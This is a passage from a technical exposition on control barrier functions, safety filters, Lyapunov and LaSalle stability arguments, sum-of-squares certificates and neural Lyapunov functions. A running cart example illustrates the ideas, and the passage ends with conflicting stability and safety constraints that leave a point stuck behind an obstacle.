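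If the inequality also holds in an open set around C, a direct argument works without Nagumo's theorem or the gradient condition. Suppose a trajectory left C, and consider the last moment at which h = 0. Just afterwards h is negative, so α(h) is too, and h' ≥ -α(h) > 0. This is a contradiction, because h would be increasing from zero and so could not be negative. If a disturbance pushes the system out of C, the same inequality brings it back towards C. Konda and colleagues prove a more general result by comparing h with the solution of a one-dimensional equation. They show that α need not be increasing and identify exactly which continuous functions can replace it.

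Some definitions require the inequality only on C, and the gradient condition is then necessary. For example, if h = x³ and x' = -1, then h' = -3x² = -3h^(2/3) on C. This satisfies the inequality with α(r) = 3r^(2/3), which extends to an increasing function on the whole number line, but the system still leaves C.

For the cart in the unit disc with α(r) = r, the condition for a positive velocity is

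u ≤ -x1 + h/(2x2).

At position 0.2 and velocity 0.2, h = 0.92 and the upper limit on u is 2.1, so the cart may accelerate hard. At (0.6, 0.7), h is only 0.15 and the cart must brake with u ≤ -0.49. On the circle, at (0.6, 0.8), the limit is -0.6, the input that keeps the cart moving along the circle. A steeper α would allow a faster approach to the circle but require harder braking later.

### Which safe sets have a barrier function

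For closed and bounded safe sets, the CBF condition excludes nothing that is actually safe. If some controller makes such a set C forward invariant, then the function h that defines C is itself a CBF on C. To prove this, Ames, Xu and colleagues fix the safe closed loop and let

a(r) = -min of h'(x) over all x with 0 ≤ h(x) ≤ r.

The minimum exists because these states form a closed and bounded set. As r grows, the minimum is over more states, so a(r) never decreases. Invariance means that h' ≥ 0 on the boundary, so a(0) ≤ 0. So some class K function α satisfies α ≥ a, and h' ≥ -a(h) ≥ -α(h) throughout C.

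The hard part is finding a set that some controller can make invariant. If the set is closed and bounded, any continuously differentiable function that is positive inside it, zero on its boundary and negative outside it is a control barrier function (CBF).

Unbounded sets are different. In an example from the same paper, x1' = -x2/2, x2' = 1 - x1³ and h = x2 - x1², so that

h' = 1 + x1h.

On the boundary, h' = 1, so every trajectory there moves inwards and C is invariant. But on any curve h = r with r > 0, h' goes to minus infinity as x1 goes to minus infinity, so no function α of h alone can bound h' from below. Mestres and Cortés (2024), in *Converse Theorems for Certificates of Safety and Stability*, prove that a polynomial system with a polynomial safe set and a polynomial safe controller always has a CBF, so some function other than h must be a CBF for this set.

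### The safety filter

A CBF can correct a learned controller without retraining it. A safety filter is a program that takes the proposed input k(x) and changes it as little as possible to satisfy the CBF inequality. At each state it solves

minimise ½|u - k(x)|² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ -α(h(x)).

This is a quadratic program, meaning its objective is quadratic in u and its constraint is linear in u. Engineers can add a control Lyapunov function to the same program, with slack in the Lyapunov constraint so that safety takes priority.

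With one constraint and unlimited inputs, the solution has a closed form. Let

m(x) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) k(x) + α(h(x))

be the margin by which the proposed input satisfies the inequality. Then

u = k(x) if m(x) ≥ 0, and u = k(x) - m(x) L_g h(x)ᵀ/|L_g h(x)|² if m(x) < 0.

The safe inputs form a half-space, so the shortest correction to an unsafe input is perpendicular to the boundary, in the direction of L_g h. The second expression makes the inequality an equality, so the filter makes the smallest correction needed. Suppose a controller proposes u = 0 at (0.6, 0.7). With the disc's h and α(r) = r, m = -0.84 + 0.15 = -0.69 and L_g h = -1.4, so the filter outputs -0.49, the limit calculated above. The filter never changes the proposal -x1 - x2 inside the disc, because h' is never negative there under that input.

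Because the correction is divided by |L_g h|², it may be very large when L_g h is close to zero and m is negative. Mestres and Cortés cite an example in which the smallest safe input is unbounded. For a control-affine system with a closed and bounded safe set, this smallest input is locally Lipschitz if, at every boundary point, some input satisfies the CBF inequality strictly. The disc does not meet this condition at (1, 0), where the cart is at rest and h' = 0 whatever the input. If the proposal is u = 0, the filter outputs about -1 on the circle just above this point and 0 just below it. Because of this jump, the theorem about Lipschitz controllers no longer applies. Xu, Tabuada and colleagues (2016), in *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control*, derive conditions that rule out such jumps when the program also includes a control Lyapunov function.

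The linear dependence on u also matters. Mestres and Cortés construct a system that is not control-affine, in which every state has a safe input but the safe inputs fall into two separate groups. Some states allow only inputs from the first group and others only inputs from the second, so any safe controller must jump between the groups.

### Limits that the input affects only indirectly

The natural barrier function for the wall is h = 1 - x1. Its rate of change, h' = -x2, does not contain the input u, so L_g h = 0 everywhere and the filter cannot use u to change h'. The input first appears in the second derivative, h'' = -u. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it before the input appears, which is 2 here. Limits on position usually have relative degree 2 when the input is a force or an acceleration.

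Xiao and Belta (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*, handle such limits by applying the barrier condition repeatedly. Their motivating example is a car that must keep its distance from the car ahead, and its equations of motion are the same as the cart's. For relative degree r, let

ψ0 = h, ψ1 = ψ0' + α1(ψ0), ..., ψr = ψ(r-1)' + αr(ψ(r-1)),

where each αi is a class K function. A high-order control barrier function is an h for which some input always achieves ψr ≥ 0, at all states where ψ0, ..., ψ(r-1) are nonnegative. For the cart, with α1(r) = α2(r) = r,

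ψ1 = 1 - x1 - x2 and ψ2 = 1 - x1 - 2x2 - u,

so the input must satisfy u ≤ 1 - x1 - 2x2.

The condition ψ2 ≥ 0 means that ψ1' ≥ -ψ1, so ψ1 stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. Then h' ≥ -h, so h also stays nonnegative if it starts nonnegative. The invariant set is therefore the set of states with x1 ≤ 1 and x1 + x2 ≤ 1, where the cart's speed towards the wall is no greater than its distance from it.

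At (-1, 1.5) the learned controller outputs -0.5, but the limit is 1 + 1 - 3 = -1, so the filter reduces the output to -1. The extra braking is unnecessary, because the learned controller alone would turn the cart back at x1 = 0.48. With these gains, the filter overrides the controller whenever the velocity exceeds 1, however far away the wall is. Setting both gains to 2 changes the limit to 4(1 - x1) - 4x2, which is 2 at this state, so the filter leaves the controller's output unchanged.

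From (-3, 4), by contrast, the learned controller alone would carry the cart to x1 = 1.24. With both gains at 1, the filter replaces the controller's proposed input of -1 with -4. The cart then moves along the line x1 + x2 = 1, so its velocity falls in proportion to its distance from the wall. It reaches the target position with velocity 1. There the learned controller takes over again and turns the cart back at x1 = 0.55.

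A starting state must satisfy every inequality in the chain. The start at (0.9, 1.2), from which the learned controller hits the wall, has h = 0.1 but ψ1 = -1.1. Raising the gain in α1 to 12 brings ψ1 up to zero. The filter then requires u ≤ -14.4, about seven times the braking that the learned controller applies, which a real motor may be unable to deliver. Xiao and Belta note that suitable functions αi exist for any start with h > 0, but not if h = 0 and h is already falling, as when a cart reaches the wall with velocity 0.5. When all the αi are linear, the method reduces to exponential CBFs, whose gains Ames and colleagues choose by pole placement, a standard technique for linear systems. Their rule gives the same minimum gain of 12 for the start at (0.9, 1.2), which is the speed of approach, 1.2, divided by the remaining distance, 0.1.

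The basic method also assumes that the coefficient of u in ψr is nonzero at every state. For h = 1 - x1, it is always -1. *High-order Barrier Functions* (2021) still requires that u not appear earlier in the chain, but it allows the coefficient to be zero at some states, provided that the inequality holds there regardless of the input. This condition can fail, as in an example from *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026), where the coefficient is zero wherever one of the state variables is zero and no choice of α1 and α2 satisfies the condition.

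### The two certificates side by side

The table compares a Lyapunov function with a barrier function in the form that Ames and colleagues use, both for a fixed closed loop.

| | Lyapunov function V | Barrier function h |
|---|---|---|
| What it proves | Trajectories stay near the target and converge to it | Trajectories that start in the safe set never leave it |
| Sign of the function | Zero at the target, positive elsewhere | Nonnegative on the safe set, negative outside |
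| Inequality | V' < 0 | h' ≥ -α(h) |
| Where it must hold | At every state of a region around the target, except the target itself | At every state of the safe set if ∇h is nonzero on its boundary; otherwise also in an open set around it |
| Which level sets become invariant | Every bounded sublevel set V ≤ c inside the region | The set h ≥ 0; smaller sets h ≥ c, with c > 0, need not be |
| Needs a target point | Yes | No |

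## Why positive definite and semidefinite conditions matter

In a stability proof, "positive definite" and "positive semidefinite" can describe the certificate V, its rate of change V', or the matrix P in a quadratic certificate V = xᵀPx. A positive definite function is zero at the origin and positive at every other state, while a positive semidefinite function is zero at the origin and never negative, but may also be zero at other states. V' is negative definite if -V' is positive definite, and negative semidefinite if -V' is positive semidefinite. A symmetric matrix is positive definite if all its eigenvalues are positive, and positive semidefinite if none is negative.

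The literature uses "semidefinite Lyapunov function" in both senses. *Semidefinite Lyapunov functions* (Iggidr, Kalitine and Outbib, 1996) uses it for a V that is itself only semidefinite, while *On reduction of differential inclusions and Lyapunov stability* (2017) uses it for a V whose rate of change has only a semidefinite bound. The difference matters because a semidefinite V may not even prove that trajectories stay near the target. If V is positive definite and only V' is semidefinite, trajectories stay near the target, and only convergence remains to be proved.

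### A certificate that vanishes away from the target

Consider the system

x1' = -x1, x2' = x2,

with V = x1². This V is positive semidefinite, since it is zero along the whole x2 axis. Its rate of change is -2x1², so V falls wherever it is positive. Yet x2 grows as e^t from any start off the x1 axis, and the origin is unstable.

With V = x1², the stability proof fails at its first step, which takes the minimum m of V on a sphere around the origin and requires m to be positive. The sphere meets the x2 axis at two points where V = 0, so m = 0. The sublevel set V ≤ c is an infinite strip around the x2 axis, and trajectories escape along it. This choice of V shows only that x1 tends to zero. Ignatyev and Ignatyev (2005), in *Partial Stability Analysis by Means of Semidefinite Lyapunov Functions*, prove theorems for this weaker goal, called partial stability, in which only some of the coordinates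 have to stay small or converge.

### When the target is a set

The function x1² would be a good certificate if the target were the x2 axis instead of the origin. *Reduction Principles and the Stabilization of Closed Sets for Passive Systems* (El-Hawwary and Maggiore, 2009) defines stability for a closed set by replacing the distance to a point with the distance to the set. The set is stable if, for every ε > 0, it has a neighbourhood such that trajectories starting there stay within ε of the set. It is asymptotically stable if trajectories from some neighbourhood also converge to it.

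The safe set C, where h ≥ 0, can be a target in this sense. Let

W(x) = max(0, -h(x)).

W is zero on C and positive outside, so it measures how badly the state violates the limit. Suppose the CBF inequality h' ≥ -α(h) holds on an open set around C. Outside C, h = -W, and therefore

W' = -h' ≤ α(-W) < 0.

With α(r) = r this gives W' ≤ -W, so the violation shrinks at least as fast as e^(-t). If the slightly larger set h ≥ -c is bounded for some c > 0 and lies where the inequality holds, the convergence proof for Lyapunov functions also works with C in place of the origin. C is then asymptotically stable as well as forward invariant, which Ames and colleagues state as a theorem. The inequality therefore brings the state back to C after a disturbance.

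The unit disc does not have this property. For h = 1 - x1² - x2², the rate of change is h' = -2x2(x1 + u), which is zero whenever the cart is at rest, whatever the input. The inequality requires h' to be positive outside the disc, so no input satisfies it at a rest state there, such as (-1.1, 0). So h is a CBF on the disc but not on any neighbourhood of it. If a gust moves the cart to (-1.1, 0), the controller u = -x1 keeps the state on a circle of radius 1.1, and the cart hits the wall.

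The ellipse V ≤ 1.25, with V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², works better. Under the braked controller, V' ≤ -0.55V on the whole plane, so h = 1.25 - V satisfies h' ≥ 0.55V ≥ -0.55h. A cart that starts at rest at 0.95, just outside the ellipse, enters it after about 0.12 time units.

A barrier function itself does not need to be definite. The stability proof requires V to be positive everywhere except at the target, so that a small value of V means the state is close to the target. The invariance proof uses only the sign of h, which shows whether the state is inside the safe set. Inside the set, h can have several peaks or none. For example, h = 1 - x1 has no peak because it grows without limit as the cart moves away from the wall.

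### Semidefinite certificates for a single point

A semidefinite V can still prove the stability of a point if a separate argument covers the motion where V is zero. Vivalda and Kalitin, in *La-Salle's Invariance Principle and Method of Semi Definite Functions*, give two such results, the first from 1978. Suppose V is zero at the origin and never negative, and V' ≤ 0 near the origin. If the origin is asymptotically stable for the trajectories that remain in the set V = 0, then it is stable for the full system. If it is asymptotically stable for the trajectories that remain in the set V' = 0, then it is asymptotically stable for the full system. Iggidr and colleagues used results of this kind to simplify earlier proofs and to extend stabilisation theorems for control-affine systems.

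In the unstable example, the equation on the set V = 0 is x2' = x2, whose nonzero solutions move away from the origin, so neither result applies. Suppose the second equation were x2' = x1 - x2³ instead. V' = -2x1² is zero only where x1 = 0, and there the equation becomes x2' = -x2³, whose solutions tend to zero. The semidefinite function V = x1² is now enough to prove that the origin is asymptotically stable, even though it doesn't depend on x2.

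Stability within the set V = 0 would not be enough to prove that the origin is stable. Suppose the cart has no controller, so its velocity x2 never changes, and let V = x2². Then V' = 0. On the set V = 0 the cart stays at rest, so the origin is stable for those trajectories. But a cart with any nonzero velocity, however small, rolls away forever, so the origin is unstable for the full system.

If the controller only brakes, with u = -x2, the cart stops after travelling a distance equal to its initial speed. It can stop anywhere, so no single position attracts all nearby starts, but each resting position is stable. Bhat and Bernstein (2003), in *Nontangency-Based Lyapunov Tests for Convergence and Stability*, call such equilibria semistable and give tests that make no assumption about the sign of V. The tests compare the direction of motion near the set of equilibria with the direction of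 the set. Near the line of equilibria, the braked cart moves in the direction (1, -1) or its opposite, which cuts across the line. The uncontrolled cart moves parallel to the line and can drift along it indefinitely.

### A rate of change that vanishes away from the target

For the controller u = -x1 - x2, the squared distance V = x1² + x2² is positive definite, but V' = -2x2² is only negative semidefinite. This is enough to prove that the origin is stable and that discs around it are invariant, since both require only that V never increases. The convergence proof does not apply, because it requires V' to stay below some negative number on a shell around the origin, and every such shell contains states at rest (x2 = 0), where V' = 0.

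A semidefinite V' can occur in a system that doesn't settle. Suppose training has produced a brake that does nothing at low speed:

u = -x1 - b(x2), with b(x2) = max(0, x2 - 0.2) - max(0, -x2 - 0.2).

Two ReLU units are enough to compute b. The squared distance from the origin now changes at the rate -2x2b(x2), which is never positive but is zero whenever the speed is at most 0.2. A cart that starts within 0.2 of the origin in the plane of position and velocity never triggers the brake, so its state circles the origin forever.

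LaSalle's invariance principle shows where trajectories converge when V' is only negative semidefinite. Let Ω be a closed, bounded and forward invariant set on which V' ≤ 0. Let E be the set of states in Ω where V' = 0, and let M be the largest invariant subset of E, which consists of the states whose trajectories lie in E at all times. Then every trajectory that starts in Ω converges to M.

The proof begins with V, which never increases along a trajectory in Ω and has a minimum there, so it approaches some limit c. Because the trajectory stays in a bounded set, it must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to certain states, called its limit points, where V = c. A trajectory that starts at a limit point passes only through limit points, so V is constant along it and V' = 0. The limit points therefore form an invariant set inside E, and the original trajectory converges to them.

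For the braked cart, E is the line x2 = 0. A cart that stays on this line always has zero velocity, so its acceleration -x1 - x2 must also be zero, which means x1 = 0. M is therefore the origin alone. Any disc can serve as Ω, so the squared distance does prove that the cart converges to the target from every starting state. For the controller whose brake does nothing at low speed, M is the disc of radius 0.2, and the cart converges to that disc. Without any brake, V' = 0 everywhere, so M is all of Ω and the principle gives no information.

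*Symbolic Reduction for Formal Synthesis of Global Lyapunov Functions* (2025) calls V a weak Lyapunov function if V' is negative semidefinite and a strict one if V' is negative definite. Weak functions are often easier to find. A typical example is the energy of a mechanical system with friction, because friction removes no energy when the velocity is zero. Applying LaSalle's principle to a weak function gives no speed of convergence, but the strict function 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² gave the cart a bound that shrinks as e^(-0.27t).

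The principle also doesn't require V to be positive definite, but without that condition it proves only convergence. Vivalda and Kalitin cite a system due to Vinograd in which trajectories that start near the origin converge to it, but some first travel far away, so the origin is unstable. *Global Lyapunov functions* (2024) uses the principle for asymptotic stability, with M = {0} as the condition on V'.

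The equations must also not change with time. Suppose the cart's brake grows stronger, so that u = -x1 - (2 + e^t)x2. The squared distance still never increases, and V' is zero only when the cart is at rest. But one solution is x1 = 0.25(1 + e^(-t)), which starts at 0.5 and approaches 0.25 because the brake becomes too strong for the pull towards the target to move the cart. Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters during operation, often lead to time-dependent equations with semidefinite bounds on V'. If V' ≤ -W(x) for a positive semidefinite W, *On reduction of differential inclusions and Lyapunov stability* establishes, under suitable conditions, only that W tends to zero along the trajectory. For this cart, that means the velocity tends to zero, as it does in the solution above.

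### Positive definite matrices

A quadratic function xᵀPx, with P symmetric, is positive definite exactly when the matrix P is, which means that all of P's eigenvalues are positive. The cart's matrix P, with rows (1.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), has eigenvalues of about 0.69 and 1.81, so V lies between 0.69 and 1.81 times the squared distance from the origin. The matrix for x1² has eigenvalues 1 and 0, so it is only positive semidefinite. A matrix can have all positive entries and still be neither. For example, the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, 1) has eigenvalues 3 and -1, and its function x1² + 4x1x2 + x2² equals -2 at (1, -1).

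If the closed loop is linear, x' = Ax, and V = xᵀPx, then V' = -xᵀQx with Q = -(AᵀP + PA), so the definiteness of V' also depends on the eigenvalues of a matrix. LaSalle's principle then reduces to a linear algebra condition, which Balan (2005) recalls in *An Extension of Barbashin-Krasovski-LaSalle Theorem to a Class of Nonautonomous Systems*. The system is asymptotically stable if P is positive semidefinite, AᵀP + PA = -CᵀC, and the pair (C, A) is detectable, meaning that every motion along which Cx remains zero converges to the origin.

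For the braked cart, the squared distance has P = I and Cx = √2 x2. A cart whose velocity remains zero must be at the target, so the pair is detectable. For the unstable system with V = x1², Cx = √2 x1. Motions with x1 = 0 can grow without bound along the x2 axis, so the pair is not detectable and the condition fails, as it should for an unstable system.

According to *Stability and Control of Functional Differential Equations*, Lyapunov had no algorithm for finding a P that makes both P and -(AᵀP + PA) positive definite, so he fixed Q and expressed the condition through the solution P of AᵀP + PA = -Q. A computer can now search for P directly. Both requirements are linear in the entries of P, so the search is a case of semidefinite programming, which optimises over positive semidefinite matrices under linear constraints. Efficient solvers can also look for one P that works for several matrices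 A at once, for example when an engineer knows the strength of a brake only roughly.

### Sums of squares

Polynomial systems need certificates of higher degree, and deciding whether a polynomial is nonnegative everywhere is hard in general. A sufficient condition is that the polynomial is a sum of squares of other polynomials, and a semidefinite program can test this. Take

p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y - x²y² + 5y⁴.

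The negative term makes it hard to see whether p can be negative. List the monomials of degree two in a vector z = (x², y², xy), and look for a symmetric matrix G, called a Gram matrix, with p = zᵀGz. Because x² times y² equals the square of xy, there are many choices:

G has rows (2, -λ, 1), (-λ, 5, 0) and (1, 0, 2λ - 1), for any number λ.

At λ = 0 the last diagonal entry is -1, so G is not positive semidefinite. It is positive semidefinite for every λ between about 0.77 and 3. At λ = 3, factoring the matrix gives

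p = ½(2x² + xy - 3y²)² + ½(3xy + y²)²,

which proves that p is never negative. In general, a polynomial is a sum of squares exactly when it has a positive semidefinite Gram matrix, and finding one means choosing the free entries so that no eigenvalue is negative.

p can be positive definite even when G is only semidefinite. This happens at λ = 3, where one eigenvalue of G is zero but the two squares are both zero only at the origin.

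To search for a Lyapunov function, the program writes V as a polynomial with unknown coefficients and requires that

V - ε|x|² and -V' - ε|x|²

are both sums of squares for a small fixed ε > 0. For a given closed loop, V' = ∇V · F is linear in the coefficients of V, so the whole search is one semidefinite program. The ε terms are needed because a sum of squares is guaranteed only to be nonnegative. Without them, the program could return V = 0 or a semidefinite function such as x1². The Gram matrix has one row for each monomial of up to half the polynomial's degree. At degree four that means 6 rows for two state variables and 91 for twelve. At degree six, twelve variables need 455.

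Most certificates hold only on part of the state space, and multipliers restrict a condition to that region. To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever g ≥ 0, it is enough to find a multiplier s such that s and p - sg are both sums of squares. Where g is nonnegative, sg is too, and p is at least sg, so p is nonnegative there, though it may be negative elsewhere.

The region of attraction certified earlier for u = -x1 - x2 + x1³ has a proof of this form. With V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2², g = 0.6 - x1² and s = 1.62(x1² + x2²),

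-V' - sg = 0.028(x1² + x2²) + x1²(0.62x1² - 2x1x2 + 1.62x2²).

The quadratic in the last bracket has positive eigenvalues, so the right-hand side is a sum of squares. V therefore decreases wherever x1² ≤ 0.6, except at the origin, and this strip contains the sublevel set V ≤ 0.75.

Multipliers also express the conditions for a barrier certificate. For the cart with u = -x1 - x2, starting states in the unit disc and unsafe states at x1 > 1, the function B = x1² + x2² - 1 satisfies three identities:

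-B = 1 · (1 - x1² - x2²),

B = (x1 - 1)² + x2² + 2(x1 - 1),

-B' = 2x2².

The first condition shows that B ≤ 0 on the disc, with the constant multiplier 1. The second shows that B > 0 beyond the wall, with multiplier 2. The third shows that B never increases. Because the starting and unsafe regions are fixed, B and the multipliers would appear linearly in these conditions if they were unknown, so a semidefinite program could find them all together.

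The problem is no longer a semidefinite program when the region depends on the certificate itself, as in the condition that B' ≤ 0 wherever B = 0, because the unknown multiplier then multiplies the unknown B. The usual method is to alternate between fixing the certificate to solve for the multiplier and fixing the multiplier to improve the certificate. Searches for an h that satisfies the CBF condition, or for a CLF and a CBF that one input can satisfy together, involve the same kind of product of unknowns.

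### What a sum-of-squares search can miss

Some nonnegative polynomials are not sums of squares. Motzkin's polynomial,

m = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 - 3x²y²,

is nonnegative because the average of x⁴y², x²y⁴ and 1 is at least their geometric mean, x²y². Suppose it were a sum of squares of polynomials qᵢ. Since m contains no x⁶ or y⁶, no qᵢ can contain x³ or y³. The absence of x⁴ and y⁴ then rules out x² and y², and the absence of x² and y² in m rules out x and y. Each qᵢ is therefore a combination of 1, xy, x²y and xy². The only way to obtain x²y² from the squares of such polynomials is to square the xy terms, so its coefficient cannot be negative. In m it is -3.

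Multiplying by a nonnegative polynomial can remove this obstacle. For Motzkin's polynomial,

(x² + y²)²m = x²y²(x² + y² + 1)(x² + y² - 2)² + (x² - y²)²,

which is a sum of squares and so proves that m is nonnegative.

A more serious limit is that some stable polynomial systems have no polynomial Lyapunov function, a possibility raised in *Algebraic Relaxations and Hardness Results in Polynomial Optimization and Lyapunov Analysis* (2012). An earlier counterexample by Ahmadi, Krstic and Parrilo (2011), x1' = -x1 + x1x2, x2' = -x2, has no polynomial Lyapunov function that works on the whole plane. However, Ahmadi and El Khadir (2018) note in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Polynomial Vector Field with Rational Coefficients* that the system's linear approximation at the origin is stable, so a quadratic function works nearby. They constructed a stable system of degree seven that has no polynomial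 Lyapunov function even near the origin.

Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, found a simpler system with this property, in which every term has degree three and every coefficient is an integer. It disproves a conjecture that polynomial certificates always exist for stable systems whose terms all have the same degree. In terms of the distance r from the origin and the angle θ, it reads

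r' = r³(5 cos 2θ - 1), θ' = r².

The state circles the origin, and during each half-turn its distance from the origin first grows by a factor of up to about 34, then shrinks by a larger factor. A Lyapunov function must decrease even while the distance grows, so it must decrease steeply with the angle during that growth. The function r²e^(-5 sin 2θ) does this, and its rate of change is -2r² times its value.

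A polynomial cannot decrease steeply enough. Suppose a positive definite P whose terms all have degree 2N never increased along trajectories. Let p(θ) be its values on the unit circle. The condition P' ≤ 0 then becomes

w(θ) = 1 - 5 cos 2θ - p'(θ)/(2Np(θ)) ≥ 0,

where p' is the derivative with respect to θ. The last term averages to zero over a full turn, so the average of w is 1. A nonnegative function's Fourier coefficients, which measure how strongly it oscillates at each frequency, cannot exceed its average in size. The coefficient of w at the frequency of cos 2θ is therefore at most 1. Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that the corresponding coefficient of p'/(2Np) is always less than 1, whatever the degree. But the two coefficients must add up to -2.5, the contribution of -5 cos 2θ, which is impossible. They extend the result to every real-analytic function near the origin, and a computer has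 checked the main proof in the Lean proof language. A quotient of two polynomials does work as a certificate.

Many engineering systems do have polynomial Lyapunov functions, at least on bounded regions. *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations* (2013) cites a result that establishes this for exponentially stable systems. The result does not cover the cubic system, which slows down too much near the origin to converge exponentially. Even when a suitable polynomial exists, its degree may be too high for a practical search. A closed loop with a neural controller is also usually not polynomial.

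### Networks that are positive by construction

A neural network can represent many functions that a low-degree polynomial cannot, but an ordinary network's output may be zero or negative anywhere. One remedy is to build positivity into the formula for V. For any network φ, the function

V(x) = |φ(x) - φ(0)|² + ε|x|², with ε > 0,

is zero at the origin and at least ε|x|² everywhere else, whatever the weights. It is also radially unbounded. The ε term matters because φ may give the same output at different states. If φ(x) = x1 and ε = 0, V is the semidefinite function x1² again.

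Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, use a quadratic form whose matrix varies with the state:

V(x) = xᵀ(L(x)L(x)ᵀ + εI)x.

A network outputs the lower-triangular matrix L(x). LLᵀ is always positive semidefinite, and adding εI raises every eigenvalue by ε, which makes the sum positive definite. With ε set to 0.001 and the largest eigenvalue bounded by roughly 100, V' ≤ -αV guarantees only that the distance to the target is at most 316e^(-αt/2) times its initial value. So a positive definite function may give only a loose bound on how far the state can travel before it converges.

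Input-convex networks have another useful property. Their hidden layers combine earlier outputs only with nonnegative weights and apply ReLU units, so the output q(x) is a convex function of the state. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, turn it into a candidate certificate with

V(x) = max(0, q(x) - q(0)) + ε|x|².

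The maximum is needed because q may have its lowest point away from the origin. V remains convex, so each sublevel set is a single piece without holes or dents. Such a set can be a poor fit for a region of attraction with a more complicated shape.

They also test Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks, which have the form V = ½|G(x) - G(0)|². The layers of G guarantee that the distance between any two outputs is between μ and ν times the distance between their inputs. Different states therefore have different outputs, and V lies between μ²|x|²/2 and ν²|x|²/2 without an ε term.

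Ledesma Martin and Pauli trained controllers for a simulated pendulum and a path-following vehicle jointly with six kinds of V, five times each, and compared the areas of the certified regions of attraction. On the pendulum, the certified area averaged 132 with Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks, 60 with a quadratic V, and 40 with an ordinary network whose positivity had to be verified separately. The ordinary network with positivity built in averaged only 25, although the results varied widely between runs. Building in positivity removes one condition from the verification but doesn't by itself enlarge the certified region. When they extended the verified regions beyond the training area for the vehicle, the quadratic V did best, averaging 56 against 24 for the Polyak-Łojasiewicz networks.

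None of these constructions guarantees that V decreases, because they ensure only that V is positive, and the decrease also depends on the controller and the equations of motion. The squared distance is positive definite for the cart under any controller, but if training produces u = x1, which pushes the cart away from its target, then V' = 4x1x2 and V rises whenever position and velocity have the same sign. Ledesma Martin and Pauli train for the decrease and then verify it separately. Cirrincione and Fagiolini enforce it with a filter that corrects the learned controller's output, but the filter cannot affect how V changes where L_g V = 0. For their robot arms, this happens on a surface of states, where the drift alone must make V fall.

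## Using two certificates at once, and when they conflict

A controller that has to reach a target and also avoid forbidden states needs an input that satisfies a CLF inequality and a CBF inequality at the same time. Both inequalities are linear in u, so one quadratic program can impose them together:

minimise ½|u|² + ½pw² over u and w

subject to L_f V(x) + L_g V(x) u ≤ -γ(V(x)) + w

and L_f h(x) + L_g h(x) u ≥ -α(h(x)).

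The slack variable w loosens the CLF inequality, and the weight p > 0 sets how heavily the objective penalizes that loosening. Engineers can replace |u|² with |u - π(x)|² to keep u close to the output of a learned controller π.

### What the slack gives up

The slack w appears only in the CLF inequality, so the chosen input satisfies the CBF inequality whatever the value of w, and the safe set stays forward invariant as long as the resulting controller is locally Lipschitz. If h is a CBF, the program also has a solution at every state, because w can be as large as needed. But the program no longer guarantees convergence, because it ensures only that V' ≤ -γ(V) + w. V may stop falling when w equals γ(V), and may rise when w exceeds it.

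The program uses some slack even where the two inequalities don't conflict, because a small w costs almost nothing. Consider the one-dimensional system x' = x + u, with V = x²/2, γ(r) = 2r and no obstacle at all. Solving the program gives u = -2x³/(1/p + x²), and the closed loop becomes

x' = x(1/p - x²)/(1/p + x²).

With p = 100, the system settles at 0.1 or -0.1 from every start except the target itself. Raising p moves these two points towards the target, but no finite p removes them. They are undesired equilibria, which are resting points of the closed loop other than the target.

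Tan and Dimarogonas (2021), in *On the Undesired Equilibria Induced by Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs*, remove all undesired equilibria inside the safe set. They first apply a nominal input that already makes V fall, which Sontag's formula can supply, and use the program to compute only a correction to it. Let F be the drift including the nominal input. At an equilibrium where the CBF inequality is inactive, F would have to equal pγ(V)ggᵀ∇V. Then ∇V · F = pγ(V)|L_g V|², which cannot be negative, but the nominal input was chosen to make ∇V · F negative. In the example, the nominal input -2x turns the drift into -x, and the system converges to zero.

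The method needs no assumptions beyond those of the original program, and it makes the target locally asymptotically stable. It also removes the undesired equilibria on the safe set's boundary at which L_g h = 0. Those with nonzero L_g h can remain, and they come from a real conflict between the two certificates.

### Compatible pairs

Mestres and Cortés call V and h compatible at a state if a single input satisfies both V' ≤ -W(x), for a fixed positive definite function W, and h' ≥ -α(h). The pair is compatible if this holds at every state of the safe set. It is strictly compatible if, at every state of the safe set other than the target, some input satisfies both inequalities strictly.

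For control-affine systems, strict compatibility implies that a smooth controller exists that is both safe and stabilising. One such controller applies the centroid of a set of valid inputs at each state. Plain compatibility does not guarantee such a controller, because there may be no way to choose valid inputs that vary continuously with the state.

For the cart, take V = 1.5x1² + x1x2 + x2² and the unit disc, h = 1 - x1² - x2². Under the learned controller u = -x1 - x2, V falls everywhere except at the target and h never falls, so the pair is compatible. The pair isn't strictly compatible, because no input can make h rise at (1, 0). Replacing the disc with the ellipse h = 1.25 - V gives a strictly compatible pair, since any input that makes V fall also makes h rise.

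A simple geometric test shows where a pair conflicts. If the inputs have no limits, each inequality allows a half-space of inputs, and two half-spaces fail to meet only if their boundaries are parallel and they lie on opposite sides of a gap. So V and h conflict at a state exactly when L_g V and L_g h are nonzero and point in the same direction, and

L_f V + W > (|L_g V|/|L_g h|)(L_f h + α(h)).

If L_g V or L_g h is zero, the definitions of a CLF and a CBF guarantee the corresponding inequality for suitable W and α. With a single input, L_g V and L_g h point in the same direction whenever they have the same sign. With several inputs, the directions coincide at far fewer states, but those states can still be enough to trap the system.

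### Stuck behind an obstacle

Let a point move in the plane with x' = u, so that the controller chooses its velocity directly. The target is the origin, and a disc of radius 1 centred at (2, 0) is forbidden:

h = (x1 - 2)² + x2² - 1.

Take V = (x1² + kx2²)/2 for some k > 0. At (3, 0), on the far side of the obstacle, ∇V = (3, 0) and ∇h = (2, 0). V decreases only if u1 < 0, but h = 0 there, so the CBF inequality requires u1 ≥ 0. No choice of α or γ resolves this conflict. The quadratic program returns u = 0 with slack γ(4.5), so the state stays at (3, 0).

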